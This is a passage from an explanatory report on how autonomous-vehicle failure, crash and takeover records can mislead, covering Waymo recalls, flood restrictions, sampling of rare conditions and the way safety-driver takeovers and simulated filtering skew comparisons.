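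Other omissions besides floods and fog are stopped school buses and dark traffic signals, which Waymo's cars have also mishandled. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that on 30 November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over closed freeway lanes, for the second time that year, and over a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

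If a condition causes one failure in 300, there is a 40% chance that a random sample of 277 failure clips contains no example of it. Conditions also combine, as when the sun is low behind a traffic signal. Six road layouts, four kinds of weather, and day or night make 48 combinations, and most of them would have few or no recorded failures even if the system were weak in all of them.

### Fixes, closed roads and takeovers

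Failure records also change when companies and regulators respond to failures. On the day its car drove into the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its fleet away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. These limits protect passengers immediately, but they also mean that the fleet will have few flood failures from then on, whether or not its software can stop for floodwater. California's ban on driverless Waymos on freeways will also reduce the number of freeway work-zone failures. An analyst comparing conditions therefore needs to know where and when the cars were not allowed to drive.

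Fixing one type of failure increases the other types' shares of the total. If an update removes most of a system's work-zone failures, intersections will account for a larger share of the remaining failures, even if the system handles intersections exactly as well as before. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes for a similar reason.

Because drivers take over to prevent some crashes, crash records and takeover records from the same drives can lead to opposite conclusions about where a system is weaker. Suppose a driver-assistance system is equally weak in work zones and on open roads, making 100 dangerous errors per million miles in each, and every error the driver misses ends in a crash. Drivers are alert around cones and catch 90 of the errors there, but only 50 on open roads. The crash record then has 10 crashes in work zones and 50 on open roads, so open roads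 look five times as dangerous. The takeover record has 90 takeovers in work zones and 50 on open roads, so work zones look nearly twice as bad.

Safety drivers also take over when nothing is wrong. In the California reports for 2022 and 2023, humans started 86% of the disengagements, and companies told their safety drivers to step in whenever they had doubts. Five of the six unnecessary takeovers in Munich came as the van approached an object it had already detected. The safety drivers may have worried that the van would lose track of the object, a problem that caused eight genuine disengagements. If so, a weakness in perception indirectly led to some of the events blamed on humans.

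According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo simulates what would have happened without each takeover and leaves the cases that would have ended harmlessly out of its count. This removes false alarms, but the count then depends on how well the simulation predicts what other road users do. The filtering also makes Waymo's figures hard to compare with those of a company that reports every takeover.
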